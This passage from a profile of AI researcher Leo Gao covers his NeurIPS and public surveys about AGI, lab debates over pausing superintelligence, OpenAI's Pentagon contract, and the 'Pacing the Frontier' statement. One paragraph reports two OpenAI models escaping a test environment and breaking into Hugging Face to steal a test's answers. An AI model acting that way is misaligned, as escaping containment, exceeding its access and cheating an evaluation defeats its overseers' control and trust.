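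Most of this gain came from stopping the loops. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its "thinking" mode off, which is the default. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. So the experiment shows that reading weights can help repair a model, but offers little evidence that it can improve a model that already works properly.

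Astra also identified the game that a network of 17,253 weights had learned to play, just by looking at the weights. Goedecke (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the network's inputs were labeled and corresponded to squares on the game's grid. A simple heatmap of the first layer was enough to recognize several of the games. Maier (2026) found in *Weight-Space Programming* that the eight experiments were uneven, with some measured over thousands of trials and others based on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

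Even so, this kind of automated reading could matter for Gao's project, because circuits in more capable models would probably be too large for people to trace by hand. In the weight-sparse paper, Gao and colleagues suspected that automated interpretability was held back mainly by a lack of simple building blocks, and hoped that sparse circuits would provide them.

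## The posts that reached a wider audience: AGI surveys, the race to superintelligence and the Pentagon contract

Gao's interpretability posts are mostly for specialists. One post that reached a wider audience reported a one-question survey he ran to settle a bet.

### Asking researchers what AGI stands for

In late 2024, Gao and some friends argued during a walk along San Francisco Bay about how much of a bubble they lived in. Gao claimed that half the attendees of NeurIPS, the world's largest AI research conference, wouldn't know what AGI is. They agreed that he would go to the conference and ask. He told the story in *My hobby*, an essay he published on Substack as nablatheta in March 2026.

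That December, Gao asked random people in the conference hall what "AGI" stands for. Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) knew. He posted the result on X and LessWrong with the comment "we live in a bubble".

Gao told people he needed help settling a bet and asked, "do you know what AGI stands for?" He then asked anyone who said yes to give the full term. He avoided asking what AGI means, because a researcher who considers the term a buzzword might refuse to define it. Most of those who didn't know said no, but a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence" and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

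Two people said yes but walked away before saying what the letters stood for. Gao left them out of the count, along with several people who refused to take part. Including the two would make little difference, since the result would be 60% if neither knew and 65% if both did.

The size of the sample matters more. At 95% confidence, the plausible values for the true share p are those that satisfy

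|0.632 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/38),

which gives a range of roughly 47% to 77%. The survey therefore doesn't rule out Gao's guess. If exactly half the attendees knew the term, a random sample of 38 would still include 24 or more of them about 7% of the time. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone knew, as long as the people he stopped were reasonably typical.

Some LessWrong readers doubted Gao's survey results or thought respondents had misled him. One pointed out that DeepMind and OpenAI had presented papers at NeurIPS for years while talking openly about AGI. This reader suspected that many researchers knew the term and dismissed it as hype, or that the conference now drew more casual attendees. Another said they would probably say no themselves, just to hear what the questioner would tell them. Gao replied that the people who said no had seemed confused,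 not dismissive.

Others asked whether the problem was language. Gao hadn't recorded where people came from, but he noted that nearly all machine learning papers are in English. Chinese researchers, for example, usually say "CNN" rather than the Chinese name for a convolutional neural network. He said he would be "extremely surprised" if many people knew the idea of AGI but not its English name. His argument is plausible, but he had no data to test it. He offered to quiz Chinese, French and German speakers at the next conference.

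Gao repeated the AGI question at NeurIPS 2025 with 115 people. The year and sample size match a survey cited in *The Atlantic*, so it was almost certainly his. The essay doesn't give the second result. If it was again near 63%, the larger sample would reduce the margin of error from about 15 percentage points to 9.

Gao also ran a smaller survey at ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference, on "p(doom)", the probability people assign to AI causing a catastrophe. The 21 answers had a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%, because a few high estimates pulled up the average. The sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about the field.

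### Polling the public

Gao then paid an online polling company to survey Americans. The company's terms prevented him from naming it alongside the results, which makes the results hard to check. Such companies give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups so that the sample matches the census.

In mid-2025, Gao asked whether AGI, described as superhuman AI, would ever be possible, and 25% of respondents thought it would. When he repeated the question about half a year later, 35% did. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, and 75% thought it would be a bad one. When the question was about AI that recursively improves itself, 12% were in favor and 69% against.

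Misinformation and deepfakes worried the most respondents (70%). Losing control of AI worried 57%, and lost jobs and lower wages worried 56%. Gao had expected job losses to feel much more immediate to people than losing control of AI. Two-thirds of respondents didn't associate existential risk from AI with either political party, and the rest split evenly between the two.

The essay also shows how much such answers can depend on wording. In one version of a question, 51% of respondents approved of a world where everyone could work on whatever they liked and robots did the rest. Gao thought the robots might have put people off, so he tried again with goods made by magic, and support fell to 38%. Another version, in which everyone earned ten times as much, got 39%. Superintelligence is at least as strange an idea, so the exact figures for it should be read with some caution, though wording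 alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 points.

Gao also used the polls to measure the bubble by whether people recognized prominent figures in AI. About 36% of respondents knew who Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was, but only 7% knew who the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was. Gao's main conclusion was that people needn't speculate about things they can carefully test. He added that approaching strangers had made him less socially anxious, because most of them were friendly.

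### The race to superintelligence

In 2025, a LessWrong post urged safety researchers at AI companies to say publicly that the race to superintelligence should stop. Gao replied that he had already been "repeatedly loud and explicit about this". He said that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it "not kill everyone" seemed "really bad", and that he wished "we could coordinate to not do that".

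A colleague at OpenAI replied that they disagreed with several statements in the post and did not support a ban or a pause. But they supported "Leo speaking his mind" and thought OpenAI and other labs should have a culture where employees feel free to discuss such issues.

Another OpenAI employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but called the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades "tiny". They expected it to take a long time to arrive, and thought people would work to prevent a disaster as the danger became apparent. They argued that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits, while computing power would keep accumulating and be ready for use once the pause ended. They would, however, "happily support" banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

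Gao's statement was milder than some others in the thread. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote, with about 70% confidence, that a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind agreed with Gao's comment, which they called "much softer and hypothetical", but thought a ban was politically unachievable. They doubted that more lab employees calling for a ban would help, since Hinton and others were already giving similar warnings, and said they would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees called for one.

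A commenter who had written a book in favor of a ban disagreed, arguing that elected officials notice when people at the labs talk about risk but never ask the government to stop everyone, including their own employer. The commenter added that even a dozen respected researchers speaking up at one lab could make it easier for their colleagues to do the same.

### Safety work inside OpenAI

Gao has also criticized how OpenAI chooses its safety research. In the same mid-2025 LessWrong thread as the debate over interpretability, one commenter wrote that safety teams at most labs mainly try to scare the public less and stop models from disobeying in ways that make them less useful. Another called this very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and "fairly false" of OpenAI. The first commenter then cited Gao's remark that OpenAI prefers safety work that also increases capabilities. The wording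 is that commenter's summary, so it is weak evidence of how strongly Gao meant it.

A longer forum comment, apparently by Gao, explains why someone might stay at OpenAI anyway. The writer mostly agreed that much of the safety work at labs falls into traps of this kind, but said that a researcher with "a strong internal compass" could disagree with the company's actions, without inventing a justification for them, and still do good work there.

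The comment's main argument is that labs are shorter of time than of computing power. Capabilities teams hate it when a safety review delays a release. They mind much less if a safety team takes 5% of the computing power, which is an enormous amount for safety researchers. Both sides can therefore gain from a deal in which the lab gives up computing power it will hardly miss and gets some good publicity, while the safety team gets to do a lot of research.

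A critic replied that if safety teams never delay a release, the arrangement is just a cheap "PR shield" around the company's real work. The critic cited OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company promised 20% of its computing power and later dissolved. The writer conceded that this reflected poorly on OpenAI, but thought the bad publicity from breaking the promise had hurt the company more than making it had ever helped. They also accepted that the arrangement is worthwhile only if the research is good.

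If the writer is right about what labs value, safety researchers can bargain for computers and salaries but not for time. A single company has little reason to slow down while its rivals keep going, which is why Gao wished everyone would coordinate.

### The Pentagon contract

Gao's next widely reported criticism of his employer, OpenAI, was about its contract with the Pentagon. On 27 February 2026, the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Hours earlier, Anthropic had turned down a similar deal because the terms did not explicitly prohibit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration said it was labeling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

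Gao criticized the deal on X over the following weekend. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026), he objected that OpenAI had let the military use its technology for "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to make it look as if there were further restrictions.

The part of the contract published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows why someone might think so. The Pentagon may not use the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not use the AI for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and directives. Both limits depend on rules that already applied to the Pentagon, so the clauses might not prevent a use that those rules allowed.

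OpenAI defended the contract by arguing that naming the laws fixed them in place, which Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said would protect against later changes in law or policy. OpenAI also said it did not have to rely on the wording alone. The models would run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon could not install them in a weapon, and OpenAI would use classifiers to detect and refuse forbidden requests. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also be involved.

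Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic expected too much of a contract. He has a point, because a technical block can stop a use that the wording permits. But the block works only if OpenAI is willing to refuse a customer who insists that the request is lawful.

Legal experts disputed the first defense in particular. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies on autonomous weapons at any time, and that nothing in the published text required it to keep the current ones. He thought the contract seemed to bind the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law, as Kahn reported, but said nobody could judge how firm the limits were without the full document. OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the full document.

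Surveillance law also has a large gap. US agencies can lawfully buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). Buying enough of it and analyzing it with AI may amount to mass surveillance. Mulligan acknowledged that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying such data, but said the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

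On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that addressed this gap by prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Buying the data is legal, so the new wording is more restrictive than "all lawful purposes", although the meaning of words like "deliberate" is open to dispute. Bullock called it a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Gao's charge therefore fits the original surveillance terms better than the amended ones, but the weapons clause still depends on the Pentagon's own rules.

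There is no evidence that Gao's post caused the amendment. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some users were switching from ChatGPT to Claude. Aidan McLaughlin, another OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", in a post with nearly 500,000 views. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an internal memo in which Altman said the company had been trying to calm things down but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

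### Pacing the Frontier

Gao joined a much larger group of lab employees in signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement released on 28 July 2026 that called for the kind of coordination he had wished for the year before. The statement warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, it asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development.

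The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed a serious security breach, described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

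A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Barak, McLaughlin and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also signed, as did Achyuta Rajaram, who worked with Gao on sparse models. The total soon passed 1,200, still a small minority of the workforce. One estimate, based on LinkedIn's employee counts, put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind.

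These numbers are far above the 50 that the Google DeepMind researcher thought unlikely in 2025, but the signers asked for much less. They wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gives the text of an earlier open letter, with over 50,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support.

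People could sign the July statement without wanting a slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a carefully planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters", which is close to Gao's argument that alignment is hard to verify.

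Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He argued that opening with AI's potential to create a better future made AI sound like a good thing that just needs extra care. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the text understated the danger but thought stronger wording would have lost it important signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and would have been much less likely to do so if it had asked them to stop. By September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described OpenAI itself as pleading for a slowdown.

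The statement Gao signed calls only for the tools needed for a slowdown, but in a public comment on it, he urged the slowdown itself. He described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody was willing to leave unilaterally, and concluded, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The comment is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote in about 2025, when he doubted that automating AI research would be a sudden turning point. He now compared recursive self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that starts when AI's ability to build better AI "reaches a critical point". He didn't say when this would happen, or whether or why he had changed his mind. But some of the people who signed with him were reporting the kind of speedup he had doubted. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that the models were doing more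 of the work every month and had "significantly increased our rate of progress".
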